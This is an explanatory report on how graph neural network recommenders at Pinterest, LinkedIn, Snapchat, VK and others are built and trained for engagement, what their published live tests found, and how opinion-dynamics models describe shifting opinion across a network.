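# Engagement optimisation and opinion shaping by recommender systems built on graph neural networks: the documented harms and the dual-use problem

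## How a graph neural network makes recommendations, and which platforms use one

A recommender system is software that chooses which items or people to show a user, such as the next video, the posts at the top of a feed, or the names under "People You May Know". Social platforms tune these systems largely for engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Critics raise two main objections. The first is that tuning for engagement may encourage compulsive use, which people continue although they want to cut down. The second is that control over what millions of people see may let a company, or anyone else who can change its software, shift opinion across a whole network.

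A graph neural network (GNN) is one kind of model that a recommender system can use. It describes each user, post or group by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours in the network of friendships, follows and views. Pinterest described a very large deployment in 2018, and Snapchat, LinkedIn and the Russian social network VK have since published accounts of theirs. GNNs are also dual-use, because a method that predicts which new connection a person will accept can serve beneficial and harmful ends with little or no change.

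### Finding candidates, then ranking them

A platform with billions of posts cannot run a computationally demanding model over all of them each time somebody opens the app, so it works in two stages. Candidate generation uses methods that need little computation to select a manageable number of posts that might suit the user. Ranking then orders those posts with a more demanding model.

VK's friend suggestions follow this pattern. Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*, list the sources of candidates as counts of past behaviour, a formula that scores two people by the friends they share, and a learned search model. At the ranking stage, the GNN scores each pair of user and candidate. That score is one input to another model, built from many small decision trees, which sets the final order.

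Pinterest, where people save images ("pins") to themed collections ("boards"), uses a GNN in both stages. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Ying, He and colleagues, 2018) describes how the GNN computes a list of numbers for each pin. The system can find candidates by looking up the pins with the closest lists, or pass the lists to the ranking model as extra information.

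### How message passing turns connections into embeddings

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. On a social platform, the nodes are users, posts or groups, and the edges are friendships, views or follows. A GNN computes a list of numbers for each node, called its embedding, and the system recommends one node to another when their embeddings match well. Recommending people to each other is a form of link prediction, which means estimating which missing edges are likely to form. VK's task is slightly narrower than standard link prediction, because its model estimates whether a user will accept a suggestion that VK displays, not whether the two people would have become friends without it.

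The model computes the embeddings by message passing, which updates each node's embedding using those of its neighbours. The first round brings in information from direct neighbours. The second brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours, which the direct neighbours absorbed in the first round, and each further round reaches one link further.

The barest version in wide use is LightGCN. He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, began with an earlier and more elaborate GNN called NGCF and removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. Taking out both the trainable matrices and the non-linear functions improved it. On a data set from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, the share of relevant items that appeared in the top 20 rose from 0.155 to 0.174. LightGCN keeps only the combining of neighbours, and it beat NGCF by about 16 per cent on average across three data sets. For a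 user $u$ the update is

$$\mathbf{e}_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}}\;\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_u^{(k)}$ is the user's embedding after $k$ steps, $N_u$ is the set of items the user has interacted with, and $N_i$ is the set of users who have interacted with item $i$. A node's degree is the size of its set. Each step divides the embedding of every item in $N_u$ by the square root of the product of the user's and the item's degrees, then adds up the results to get the user's new embedding. Items update by the same rule with the roles reversed. The division stops the values in the embeddings from growing at every step.

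After the last step the model averages the embeddings from all the steps, including the starting one, and scores each pair of user and item by the inner product

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \mathbf{e}_u^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i$$

that is, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The averaging matters because message passing blurs differences. When He and colleagues used only the final step's embeddings, accuracy mostly peaked at two steps and was at its worst at four. Training adjusts nothing but the starting embeddings, with the aim that items a user has interacted with score above items the user has not.

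### A worked example

Suppose user A has watched videos 1 and 2, user B has watched videos 2 and 3, and nobody else has watched any of them. A, B and video 2 each have degree 2, while videos 1 and 3 have degree 1. The edges connecting video 2 to A and to B each have weight 1/√(2×2), or 1/2. The edge between B and video 3 has weight 1/√(2×1), or about 0.707.

Video 3 has no edge to A, but the path A–2–B–3 connects them. Information about video 3 enters B's embedding in the first step, video 2's in the second and A's in the third. The weight along this path is 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.707 = 0.177. Summed over all paths, A's embedding at the third step is 0.53 times the starting embedding of video 1, plus 0.50 times that of video 2 and 0.177 times that of video 3. A has never watched video 3, but A's embedding now includes a contribution from it, which adds to the score between the two.

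The weights also depend on the shared video's popularity, so two people who both watched an obscure video influence each other much more than two who both watched a hit. He and colleagues point out that one user's influence on another after two steps grows with the number of items they share, and shrinks with the popularity of those items and with the other user's activity. If a thousand people had watched video 2, the weight of the path from video 3 to A would fall by a factor of about five hundred, to about 0.00035.

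If we add a video 4 whose viewers have no chain of shared viewing that leads to A, message passing gives it no weight in A's embedding, however many steps the model takes. Its score for A need not be zero, because the inner product of two unrelated lists can be almost any number, but nothing in the record of views makes the two lists more similar.

The method therefore reproduces any homophily (the tendency of similar people to be connected) in the graph. If supporters of two parties watch almost entirely different videos, nearly all the weight stays within each group, even though the model has no data on anyone's politics. Whether such recommendations push the groups further apart over time depends on how people respond to them.

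Some designs rely on homophily explicitly. *Graph Neural Networks for Social Recommendation* (Fan et al., 2019) combines a graph of users and items with a graph of friendships, on the premise that people's preferences resemble those of their friends or are influenced by them. LightGCN may also rely on similarity between users. He and colleagues found that the embeddings of users with overlapping histories were more alike with message passing than without it, and conjectured that this smoothing is the main reason LightGCN works.

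Engineers also partly decide which connections the graph contains. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Snapchat first used a graph of friendships, then replaced it with one that joins only users who have recently interacted, because old friendships were a poor guide to new ones. Snapchat also found that searching for candidates with a user's own embedding could limit variety, so it now searches with the embeddings of the user's friends. *LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how LinkedIn adds edges that no member created. It links each member who has few connections with about 50 well-connected members who have similar profiles. This helps newcomers by giving the model more connections to use, but it also deliberately makes the graph join similar people.

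### What attention and sampling add

In LightGCN the weight of an edge depends only on the degrees of the two nodes it connects, so a close friend and a forgotten acquaintance with the same number of connections count equally. Graph attention networks (GATs) learn the weights instead. In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) train a small function that takes the embeddings of a node and one of its neighbours and scores how much that neighbour matters. The model rescales the scores so that they add up to one over the neighbourhood, and uses them as the weights in the sum. The researchers tested the method on citation networks and protein data, but platforms have since applied it to recommendations. Zhao and colleagues found that attention-based models performed best for friend suggestions at Snapchat, and suspect that this is because a heavily connected user's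 neighbours differ so much in importance. VK's ranker uses a later variant, GATv2.

The other obstacle is size. VK's graph has 194 million users and 28 billion edges, and tens of millions of people can be within two steps of a single user. GraphSAGE, introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), draws a fixed number of neighbours at random at each step and combines only those. The paper's experiments used 25 neighbours at the first step and 10 at the second. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that with sampling, the memory and time needed for each batch of training examples don't depend on the size of the whole graph.

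GraphSAGE can also compute embeddings for nodes that were absent during training, which is an advantage on a platform where new posts arrive every second. It learns a function that computes a node's embedding from the node's features, such as its text, and those of its neighbours. LightGCN instead learns a starting embedding for each user and item, so it has no starting embedding for a user or item that appeared after training.

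Pinterest's GNN, PinSage, chooses a pin's neighbours by simulating short random walks from it through the graph and counting the visits to each other node, instead of drawing neighbours at random. The most visited nodes become the neighbourhood, and the visit counts become the weights. This weighting alone improved Ying and colleagues' offline measure of quality by 46 per cent. PinSage also starts from the text and image of each pin, which qualifies what the worked example showed, because two pins with no path between them can still end up with similar embeddings if they look alike. In a GNN of this sort, homophily in the graph strongly influences what people see, but it is not the only influence.

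### Methods that resemble GNNs

Some models use a graph but are not GNNs. Older methods such as DeepWalk also run random walks, but they learn each node's embedding directly, without combining neighbours' embeddings, so that nodes on the same walks get similar embeddings. PinSage uses its walks only to pick the neighbours and then passes messages between them. Zhao and colleagues report that the two approaches complement each other at Snapchat, and that the older methods can do better where linked nodes tend to differ.

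Twitter's 2023 recommendation code contained two more graph methods that did not use message passing, SimClusters and TwHIN. The newsletter article *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* lists both as parts of the old system. SimClusters described users and posts by the communities of accounts they were associated with. TwHIN learned an embedding for each node directly from the edges.

A newer design at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is easier to mistake for a GNN. In *ConnectionMind*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a graph of users, friends, groups, creators and videos, and train a large language model to move through it edge by edge, from a user to a video worth recommending. They present this as an alternative to GNNs, arguing that combining all of a user's neighbours into one embedding adds noise because only a few friends, pages or groups are relevant to any given recommendation.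 Meta has put the system into its production pipeline, which is good evidence that it uses the social graph to recommend videos, but not evidence that it uses a GNN.

Sequence models instead use the order of a user's own actions. X, formerly Twitter, published ranking code of this kind on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X (2026) describes two stages in the text accompanying the May version of the code. To find posts from accounts the user does not follow, one network turns the user's features and history into an embedding, another turns each post into an embedding, and the system picks the posts that match the user most closely. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then uses the user's history and the candidate posts to predict how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise act on each post. The system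 also fetches some graph data, such as scores for mutual follows, but the description includes no message passing.

Utushkin and colleagues note that in a model with separate networks for the two sides, a user's embedding depends only on that user's own features, but in a GNN a single new friendship can change the embeddings of many people who had no part in it.

A system can also combine these categories. LinkedIn's takes a GraphSAGE-style embedding, appends a member's last hundred or so activities, and runs both through a transformer. In offline tests on feed data, the combined system was almost 6 per cent more accurate than the GNN alone.

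### Which platforms report using one

The most reliable information comes from papers by the companies' own engineers, but these describe the system at the time of writing, and companies often replace such systems. For Pinterest, *MultiBiSage* (2022) still lists PinSage as deployed four years after its introduction. It also proposes a successor that learns from six graphs instead of one, but reports results only from offline tests.

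| Platform | What the company reports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | GNN (PinSage) for related pins and the home feed | Ying and colleagues, 2018; *MultiBiSage*, 2022 |
| LinkedIn | GNN embeddings for the feed, job suggestions, people suggestions and advertising | Borisyuk and colleagues, 2024 |
| Snapchat | GNN embeddings for friend suggestions, short videos, camera effects ("lenses"), name search and the detection of abusive accounts | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 |
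| VK | GNN for ranking friend suggestions; not part of the content feed's ranking | Utushkin and colleagues, 2026 |
| Meta | Language model that follows paths through a social graph to videos; no message passing | Han and colleagues, 2026 |
| X | Transformer over each user's engagement history; no GNN described | X, 2026 |

None of these papers covers TikTok's For You feed, so the model behind it has to be treated as unknown. The paper on Meta covers only one video recommender, so it doesn't establish which models the company's other products use.

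Snapchat describes the heaviest reliance on GNNs. Zhao and colleagues report that more than 35 product launches in two years used their GNN software, and that GNN embeddings are the largest single source of candidates for friend suggestions. They also use embeddings trained on the friendship graph to help rank lenses and detect bad actors, so friendship patterns can affect parts of the app that have nothing to do with making friends.

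### Three grades of link to graph networks

Much of the strongest evidence on harm comes from platforms at the bottom of that table, or from sources outside it. To help readers judge what GNNs in particular do to people, this report gives each finding one of three grades for how closely it is connected to GNNs.

- **Direct:** the study varied the GNN itself, for instance by giving some users a system with a new GNN and leaving the rest with the old system.
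- **Partial:** the company reports a GNN in the system at issue, but the study did not vary it.
- **Unknown:** the company has not disclosed the model, or the model is of another kind.

Published code does not always settle whether a platform's recommender uses a GNN. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that key parameters, the sets of input features and the trained model weights were missing from Twitter's 2023 release or appeared only in abstract form. X's May 2026 release includes a trained model, but only a miniature one. Published code also goes out of date quickly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists posts in which X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to update the algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours" and to replace it with a "lightweight version of Grok", the language model of his company xAI. A grade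 therefore applies to one product at a particular date, not to a whole company. For example, an experiment on VK's content feed would not earn a direct or partial grade just because VK uses a GNN to suggest friends.

VK's live test of its new ranker gives direct evidence of the new GNN's effect, because randomly chosen users got its scores and the others did not. But the previous production system, WalkGNN, was also a GNN, so the test measures the effect of a better GNN and doesn't show what would happen if VK used none.

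The grades measure relevance, not quality. A large randomised experiment on a feed with an undisclosed model may be excellent evidence of how ranking for engagement affects people, while a GNN paper with a direct link may not include any measure of harm. How far the experiment's findings apply to GNNs depends on what causes the effect. If a feed makes people angrier because its owner rewards the model for replies, a GNN trained on the same reward will probably have a similar effect. If the effect comes from the way information spreads between neighbours in a graph, results from a sequence model such as X's are a poor guide to it.

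## What the networks are trained to maximise, and what companies' live tests found

Engineers' choices determine whether a GNN promotes engagement, since message passing has no built-in link to it. Engineers decide which behaviour the network learns to predict, which connections go into its graph, how much each connection counts, and how a later ranking model uses its output. Companies then test the result in an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get a changed system and the rest keep the old one.

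### Which behaviour counts as success

VK's friend suggestions are a simple case. Every time VK displays a possible friend, it records whether the user adds that person. An addition gives the model a positive example. Doing nothing gives it a negative example, and so does hiding the suggestion. The model estimates the probability $p$ of an addition, using only what VK knew when it made the suggestion. The cross-entropy loss measures how far off that estimate was:

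$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the user adds the person} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all the recorded suggestions. If the model gives a suggestion an 80 per cent chance of being accepted and the user accepts it, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the user ignores it, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Over the 1.4 billion suggestions in VK's training data, the average loss is lowest when the model's estimates match how often users accept.

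This formula doesn't reward time spent in the app or account for anything that happens after a user adds a friend. Utushkin and colleagues give the same label to a friendship that lasts for years and to one that the user regrets the next day.

Snapchat's first GNN was trained to give linked users similar embeddings, regardless of the link's history. Zhao and colleagues later replaced those examples with friendships that formed over the following days, and they note that the new set-up could also use ignored suggestions and blocked accounts as negative examples. At Pinterest, Ying and colleagues treated two pins as related if a user interacted with one immediately after the other, and trained PinSage to score such pairs above unrelated ones by a set margin.

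LinkedIn's notification system has labels that are closer to engagement as an end in itself. In *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn*, He, Ding and colleagues (2025) train one GNN to predict whether a member will click on a notification and whether the click will lead to a "professional interaction". A like, a comment or a long stay on the content counts as a professional interaction. The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses for each prediction, and engineers can change the weights to favour one.

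TikTok has tested a GNN whose main label is attention. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-GRec*, calculate the label for each video shown to a user as

$$y = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ s + p - n)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user stayed longer than a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise, $p$ counts positive actions such as likes, comments and shares, and $n$ is 1 if the user gave negative feedback. Watching past the threshold is enough for a positive label, even if the user does nothing else. Negative feedback cancels it, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. But if the same user also liked the video, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 and the label is positive again.

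Meta's ConnectionMind, the language model that follows paths through a social graph, also learns from engagement. Han and colleagues first train it to imitate the shortest paths from users to videos they engaged with. They then let it explore the graph and give it a reward. Half of the reward depends on how well the videos it finds match the ones the user engaged with. The other half depends on whether each step led towards such a video and followed an edge that exists in the graph.

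### Which connections go into the graph

Engagement can also enter the model through the graph. LinkedIn's notification graph has edges for clicks, edges for fixed facts such as a member's job title, and "affinity" edges that join members to the people whose posts or notifications they have engaged with over a longer period. There are about 77 billion affinity edges and roughly 9 billion click edges. LinkedIn rebuilds the graph every day, so a click becomes both a training label and an edge that changes the embeddings of the member and of others nearby.

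Pinterest's graph has moved in the same direction. PinSage's graph recorded only which pins people saved to which boards. *MultiBiSage* adds interactions such as following, adding to a shopping cart and "long clicks", and outperformed PinSage on several offline measures of engagement.

TikTok's test used a graph of videos. The edge between two videos is strong if many pairs of users clicked on both. Each such pair adds $1/(\alpha + m)$ to the edge's strength, where $m$ is the number of items both users clicked on and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha$ set to 1, a pair with two clicks in common adds $1/3$, and a pair with 99 in common adds $1/100$. Xue and colleagues give the second pair less weight because its members may just be very active users who browse at random.

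LinkedIn weights the edges in its graph for suggesting people by how closely two members' circles overlap:

$$w_{uv} = \frac{\text{connections in common}}{\sqrt{\text{connections of } u}\;\sqrt{\text{connections of } v}}$$

Two members with 100 and 400 connections who share 20 of them get a weight of 20/(10 × 20), or 0.1. If each had only 50 connections and they still shared 20, the weight would be 0.4. The formula therefore gives more weight to pairs in a close group, such as a small team, than to well-connected people who share only a small fraction of their connections. VK's attention layers instead learn the weights from the record of accepted suggestions.

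Zhao and colleagues report that defining the graph carefully can have more effect than work on the GNN itself, and that sparser graphs with more reliable edges usually did better at Snapchat. An outsider who knows that a platform uses a GNN, but not what counts as an edge, doesn't know one of the main factors that determine what the system recommends.

### How the score reaches the screen

Most of these companies compute embeddings in advance and feed them into a separate model that makes the final decision. LinkedIn refreshes its members' embeddings daily. When a notification is ready, a ranking model combines the stored embeddings with other information to determine whether to send it and with what priority.

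This separation means that the GNN and the ranker can be trained for different goals, so the GNN's training label alone does not determine what the whole system maximises. VK trains both on accepted friend suggestions, but Snapchat uses embeddings trained for friend suggestions to rank camera effects. A company could likewise train a GNN on an innocuous label such as shared interests, then pass its embeddings to a ranker tuned for watch time.

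TikTok's design trains the GNN and the ranker together. When the ranker makes a wrong prediction, training corrects both, so the embeddings come to reflect what keeps people watching. The GNN must also reconstruct each video's features, which stops it from discarding other information about the videos. The final ranking score is a weighted sum of two predictions, one for how long the user will stay and one for a broader reward, and Xue and colleagues can change the weights.

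### What the live tests found

The table lists the main recent tests. Percentages are relative changes from the baseline, and the last column shows how closely each test relates to GNNs.

| Test | Change and baseline | Length and size | Main results | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VK friend suggestions (Utushkin and colleagues) | New GNN's score added to the ranker, against the previous production ranker | Two weeks; number of users not reported | Friend additions from suggestions +16.0%; users adding a suggested friend +11.5%; time in the content feed +0.28% | Direct |
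| Snapchat friend suggestions (Zhao and colleagues) | Graph of recent interactions, against a graph of all friendships | Not reported | +8.9%, +5.8% and +10.8% on unspecified business metrics | Direct |
| LinkedIn notifications (He and colleagues) | GNN embeddings added, against a ranker without them | 14 days; 6% of traffic treated, 8% control | Sessions +0.07%; weekly active users +0.10%; click rate +0.62% in the app and +0.30% for push notifications | Direct |
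| TikTok video ranking (Xue and colleagues) | GNN trained jointly with the ranker, against the production system | Not reported | Time per session +0.133%; active days in the last seven +0.0262%; videos skipped per user −0.317% | Direct |
| Meta video recommendations (Han and colleagues) | Language model plus a small GNN, against the production system | Several weeks; tens of millions of users | Watch time +0.43%; daily video sessions +0.22% | Partial |

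VK's result is the clearest example of a better GNN changing what people do. On past data, the new model ranked a suggestion that a user had accepted above one that the same user had not accepted in about 63 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for VK's earlier GNN and 50 per cent by chance. That fairly small improvement produced 16 per cent more friend additions. The number of people adding friends rose by less, so each of them added about 4 per cent more friends on average. Utushkin and colleagues give no figure for all new friendships on VK, so some of the additions may have replaced friends whom users would otherwise have found by searching. The test may also have involved far fewer people than the 194 million in VK's graph.

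The rise in feed time is smaller but more surprising, because the GNN was trained only to predict friendships, not to increase time spent, and it does not rank the feed. Utushkin and colleagues explain the rise as a side effect of people having more connections and so receiving more content. That is plausible, but the test does not rule out other causes, such as new friends' messages bringing people back to the app.

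Snapchat's figures are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues do not match them to metrics. Its first GNN launch, added to a system that had found candidates by searching through friends of friends, brought reported gains of 10, 11.6 and 7 per cent. The later switch to a graph of recent interactions brought gains of a similar size, as did searching with the embeddings of a user's friends (10.2 and 13.9 per cent). A change to graph attention brought 6.5 and 2.92 per cent. The paper presents these collectively as results, some global and some regional, for measures such as new friends made, suggestions that led to two-way communication, and daily savings in running costs. The 10.8 per cent gain reported for the recent-interaction graph could therefore refer to friendships or money. The figures are good evidence that Snapchat found the change valuable, but they can't support a claim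 that it increased friendships by any particular amount.

LinkedIn's notification test is the best guide to what adding a GNN does, because the control group's ranker had no GNN embeddings. The effects were small but statistically significant. Moderately active members responded most, with 0.36 per cent more sessions, 0.23 per cent more weekly active users and a 1.16 per cent higher click rate. Highly active members had 0.10 per cent more sessions. He and colleagues at LinkedIn infer from the overall rise in weekly active users that the system also brings back less active people, but they publish no separate figures for dormant members, the third group in the test. If the three groups cover everybody, sessions among dormant members must have risen by less than the overall 0.07 per cent, or even fallen, because sessions in the other two groups rose by more than that.

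Click rates rose by 2.62 per cent for notifications about connections, such as birthdays and new jobs, and by 0.93 per cent for news and trending posts. The ranker selects which notifications LinkedIn sends, but the results do not include the number sent. Some of the extra sessions might therefore come from more frequent notifications, although the higher click rates suggest that the selection also improved.

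The production baseline in TikTok's test combined hand-written rules with advanced models, and Xue and colleagues do not say whether it already included a GNN. The number of active days in the past week, which they describe as a measure of "short-term user retention and habit formation", rose by 0.0262 per cent. If the average user opened the app on five days a week, that would be about one extra day per week for every 760 users. The test shows that TikTok has tried a GNN on live traffic, but Xue and colleagues do not name the For You feed or report that the company kept the model, so the system behind that feed today is still unknown.

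Meta's published figures cover the whole system, so they do not separate the language model's effect from that of the GNNs. Because the language model is expensive to run, Meta uses it only for the most active 5 to 10 per cent of users, and justifies the cost by those users' value and "retention leverage". Everybody else gets a small GNN that learns to imitate the language model's paths. In an offline test, ConnectionMind's top ten recommendations included 88 per cent more of the relevant videos than those of a GNN already in production. In the live test, the margin of error was 0.14 percentage points for watch time and 0.13 for sessions, so the rise in sessions could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.35 per cent.

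### Why the percentages vary so much

The gains tend to be smaller on metrics that depend less directly on the GNN's decisions. VK's 16 per cent gain was in the suggestions that the model ranks, while its 0.28 per cent gain was in a feed that the model doesn't rank. At LinkedIn, Borisyuk and colleagues found in 2024 that adding GNN embeddings to the search for possible contacts raised new connections by 2.4 per cent, sessions by 0.2 per cent and weekly active users by 0.1 per cent. When Snapchat used GNNs to find candidates for its two video products, the gains ranged from 0.35 to 3.17 per cent on measures such as viewing time, total time in the app and subscriptions.

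The size of a gain also depends on what the new system is compared with. In 2018 Pinterest tested PinSage against systems that recommended pins from their images or text alone, and the share of recommended pins that people saved was 10 to 30 per cent higher with PinSage. (The PinSage paper's introduction mentions improvements in engagement of 30 to 100 per cent, but its section on the live tests gives only the lower range.) *OmniSage* (2025) describes a newer Pinterest model that raised saves across the site by more than 1.7 per cent. The two measures differ, so they don't show exactly how much the gains have shrunk, but a company that has spent years improving its recommender has less left to gain.

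For someone who spends an hour a day in VK's feed, 0.28 per cent is ten seconds, but small gains add up across many users. If 100 million people each watched half an hour of video a day, a rise of 0.43 per cent would add about 215,000 hours of viewing every day. That total explains why companies pursue such gains, but it doesn't measure harm. The same average rise could mean about eight extra seconds a day for everyone, or an extra hour for 215,000 people and no change for the rest, which are very different outcomes.

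LinkedIn is the only company here to break its results down by how active people were. Meta, which gives its heaviest users a different model from everyone else, reports only the average. The breakdown matters for any argument about compulsive use, because heavy users may respond differently from others.

### The companies' case that users benefit

The companies argue that these systems give people things they want. Snapchat says its friend suggestions aim to help users find their real-life friends on the platform. More connections also make a social app more useful, particularly to newcomers, whose feeds would otherwise have little in them. On this view, people spend more time in the feed because the service is better.

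The strongest published support comes from job recommendations at LinkedIn. Borisyuk and colleagues added GNN embeddings to a feature that suggests jobs for which a member has a good chance, and the share of applications that received a positive response within seven days rose by 1 per cent. A positive response, unlike a click, is something the applicant was seeking, but one applicant's success may come at another's expense, so the benefit to job seekers as a whole could be smaller. LinkedIn also gained, as premium subscription renewals rose by 0.3 per cent.

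Snapchat also reports that the embeddings it had trained for friend suggestions improved its detection of bad actors by 26 and 27 per cent, again without naming the metrics. If the figures measure what they appear to, the model that encourages people to connect also helps protect them from abuse.

For video, the companies cite fewer skips as a sign of more relevant recommendations. TikTok's skips fell while time per session rose, which is consistent with either a better service or a more effective hold on attention. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes a live test of a short-video recommender that was not a GNN. Videos watched per session rose by 9 per cent, from 28.5 to 31.2, and dislikes fell by 8 per cent, but total viewing time hardly changed (−0.03 per cent). So a recommender can find videos that people are less likely to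 skip without taking up more of their time. Whether this test appears to show a large increase in engagement or none depends on whether engagement is measured by videos watched or by viewing time.

Some of the companies' claims go well beyond their data. Han and colleagues write that ConnectionMind increased users' trust, and that the rise in video sessions suggests a stronger sense of community. Their test measured exposure, watch time and sessions, but not trust or community, and people may open an app more often for many other reasons.

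In a separate study, Pinterest showed people a pin and two recommendations for it, and asked which was more closely related to the pin. When they had a preference, they chose PinSage's recommendation about 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the embeddings captured something people recognise as similarity, but Pinterest didn't ask them whether they were glad to have spent longer on the site.

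### What the tests leave out

In these tests, the companies did not ask users how they felt, whether they wanted to cut down, or what they thought about any political or social question. The results therefore provide no direct evidence, in either direction, about well-being, compulsive use or opinion. Finding out whether engagement tracks what people want would require different experiments. In LinkedIn's notification test, which came closest to measuring quality, He and colleagues planned to record how often a click led to a like, a comment or a long stay, but their table of live results omits that measure.

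Most of the tests with a stated length lasted two weeks, and early results can mislead. When LinkedIn first used GNNs to find posts for its feed, the gains faded and sometimes turned negative after a few days. Borisyuk and colleagues traced the problem to a filter that removed posts members had already seen. The filter ran after the GNN had selected candidate posts. Because the GNN's scores changed little from day to day, it kept selecting the same posts, which the filter then removed. Engagement improved steadily once the engineers moved the filter to an earlier stage, and the system later raised the number of members who engaged with the feed each day by 0.5 per cent. A two-day test would have missed the problem. Two weeks could likewise be too short to detect a habit that takes months to form, or a gain that disappears once people tire of a new kind of recommendation.

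Companies also choose which tests to publish, and they have little reason to publish one that failed, or one that raised engagement while making users unhappy. Zhao and colleagues count more than 35 launches at Snapchat but do not say how many other changes the company tried and dropped. They warn that better scores on past data eventually stop producing better results with live users, so the company probably dropped many. Even if every published number is accurate, the average effect of adding or improving a GNN is probably smaller than these papers suggest, and its unwelcome effects are probably under-reported.

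Running the experiment inside a single network is a further limitation. VK friendships are mutual, so when a user with the new ranker adds somebody from the control group, both gain a connection and may see more posts. This makes the two groups more alike, so the measured difference in feed time may understate the real effect. The problem would be worse when measuring opinion. If a recommender changed what some users believed and they influenced their friends, the change would spread to the control group, and much of it would not show up in the comparison.

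## The mathematics of shifting opinion across a network

Researchers use models of opinion dynamics to study how opinions spread between friends. In these models, every node in a graph has an opinion and keeps adjusting it to those of its neighbours. With one of them, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, researchers can calculate how a new link, or a change in a few people's opinions, would affect everybody else. The calculation is slow on large networks, so researchers have recently trained GNNs to speed it up. In most of this work the GNN selects which people to influence, which is a different job from the one it does in a recommender.

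### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

The model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, gives each person two opinions on an issue. In the version used here, both run from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. The inner opinion, $s$, never changes. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) describes it as the opinion a person would hold "in a social vacuum". The expressed opinion, $z$, is the one other people see, and it changes as people interact. At each step, a person's new expressed opinion is a weighted average of that person's own inner opinion and the neighbours' expressed opinions:

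$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{s_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}\, z_j}{1 + \sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of person $i$'s neighbours and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$. The inner opinion always has a weight of 1. If every link has a strength of 1, the inner opinion makes up half the total weight for someone with one friend and 1/81 for someone with 80 friends.

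If everybody keeps updating, the expressed opinions settle at an equilibrium:

$$\mathbf{z} = (L + I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{s}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{z}$ list everyone's inner and expressed opinions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $L$ is the graph's Laplacian, with a row and a column for each person. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of one person's links. The entry for two linked people is minus the strength of their link, and all other entries are zero.

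The update looks much like message passing, but $z$ stands for an opinion, whereas a GNN's embedding is trained to predict behaviour. A GNN can therefore make two users' embeddings more alike without making their opinions more alike.

The polarisation index is the average of the squared expressed opinions:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2$$

The index is 0 if everyone expresses a neutral opinion and 1 if everyone is at an extreme. It measures how far people are from neutral, which may differ from how far they are from each other. If everyone expressed +1, the index would be 1 even though nobody disagreed. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (2017) uses a measure that first subtracts the average opinion, so it would be 0 for this group. The choice of measure has political consequences, because lowering the index means moving people towards whatever position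 the researcher has labelled 0.

### A three-person example

Suppose A, B and C form a chain, with A linked to B and B linked to C. Both links have strength 1, and the inner opinions are +1, 0 and −1. Then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (L+I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{8}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A's expressed opinion is five eighths of A's inner opinion plus two eighths of B's and one eighth of C's, as the first row of the second matrix shows. That comes to 0.625 + 0 − 0.125, or 0.5. By the same reasoning, C's expressed opinion is −0.5 and B's is 0. The index is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 0.167. It would be 0.667 if the three had no links, so contact through B has made A and C much more moderate.

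The table shows how three changes affect the chain. Disagreement is the sum of the squared differences in opinion across all the links.

| Situation | A | B | C | Average opinion | Polarisation index | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| New link between A and C | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.375 |
| A's only link cut | 1 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.519 | 0.11 |
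| A's expressed opinion held at 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.27 | 0.133 | 0.20 |

Linking the two ends cuts the index to a quarter of its original value. Cutting A's only link instead more than triples it, because A returns to +1 while B, who now hears only from C, moves toward C's opinion. But disagreement falls from 0.50 to 0.11, since A no longer has anyone to disagree with. A platform that measured only disagreement between connected users would count this as an improvement.

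Holding A's expressed opinion at 0 lowers the index from 0.167 to 0.133. It also moves the average opinion from 0 to −0.27, because B still hears C's negative opinion but no longer hears a positive one from A. An intervention can therefore reduce polarisation while shifting opinion towards one side, and anyone who looked only at the index would miss the shift.

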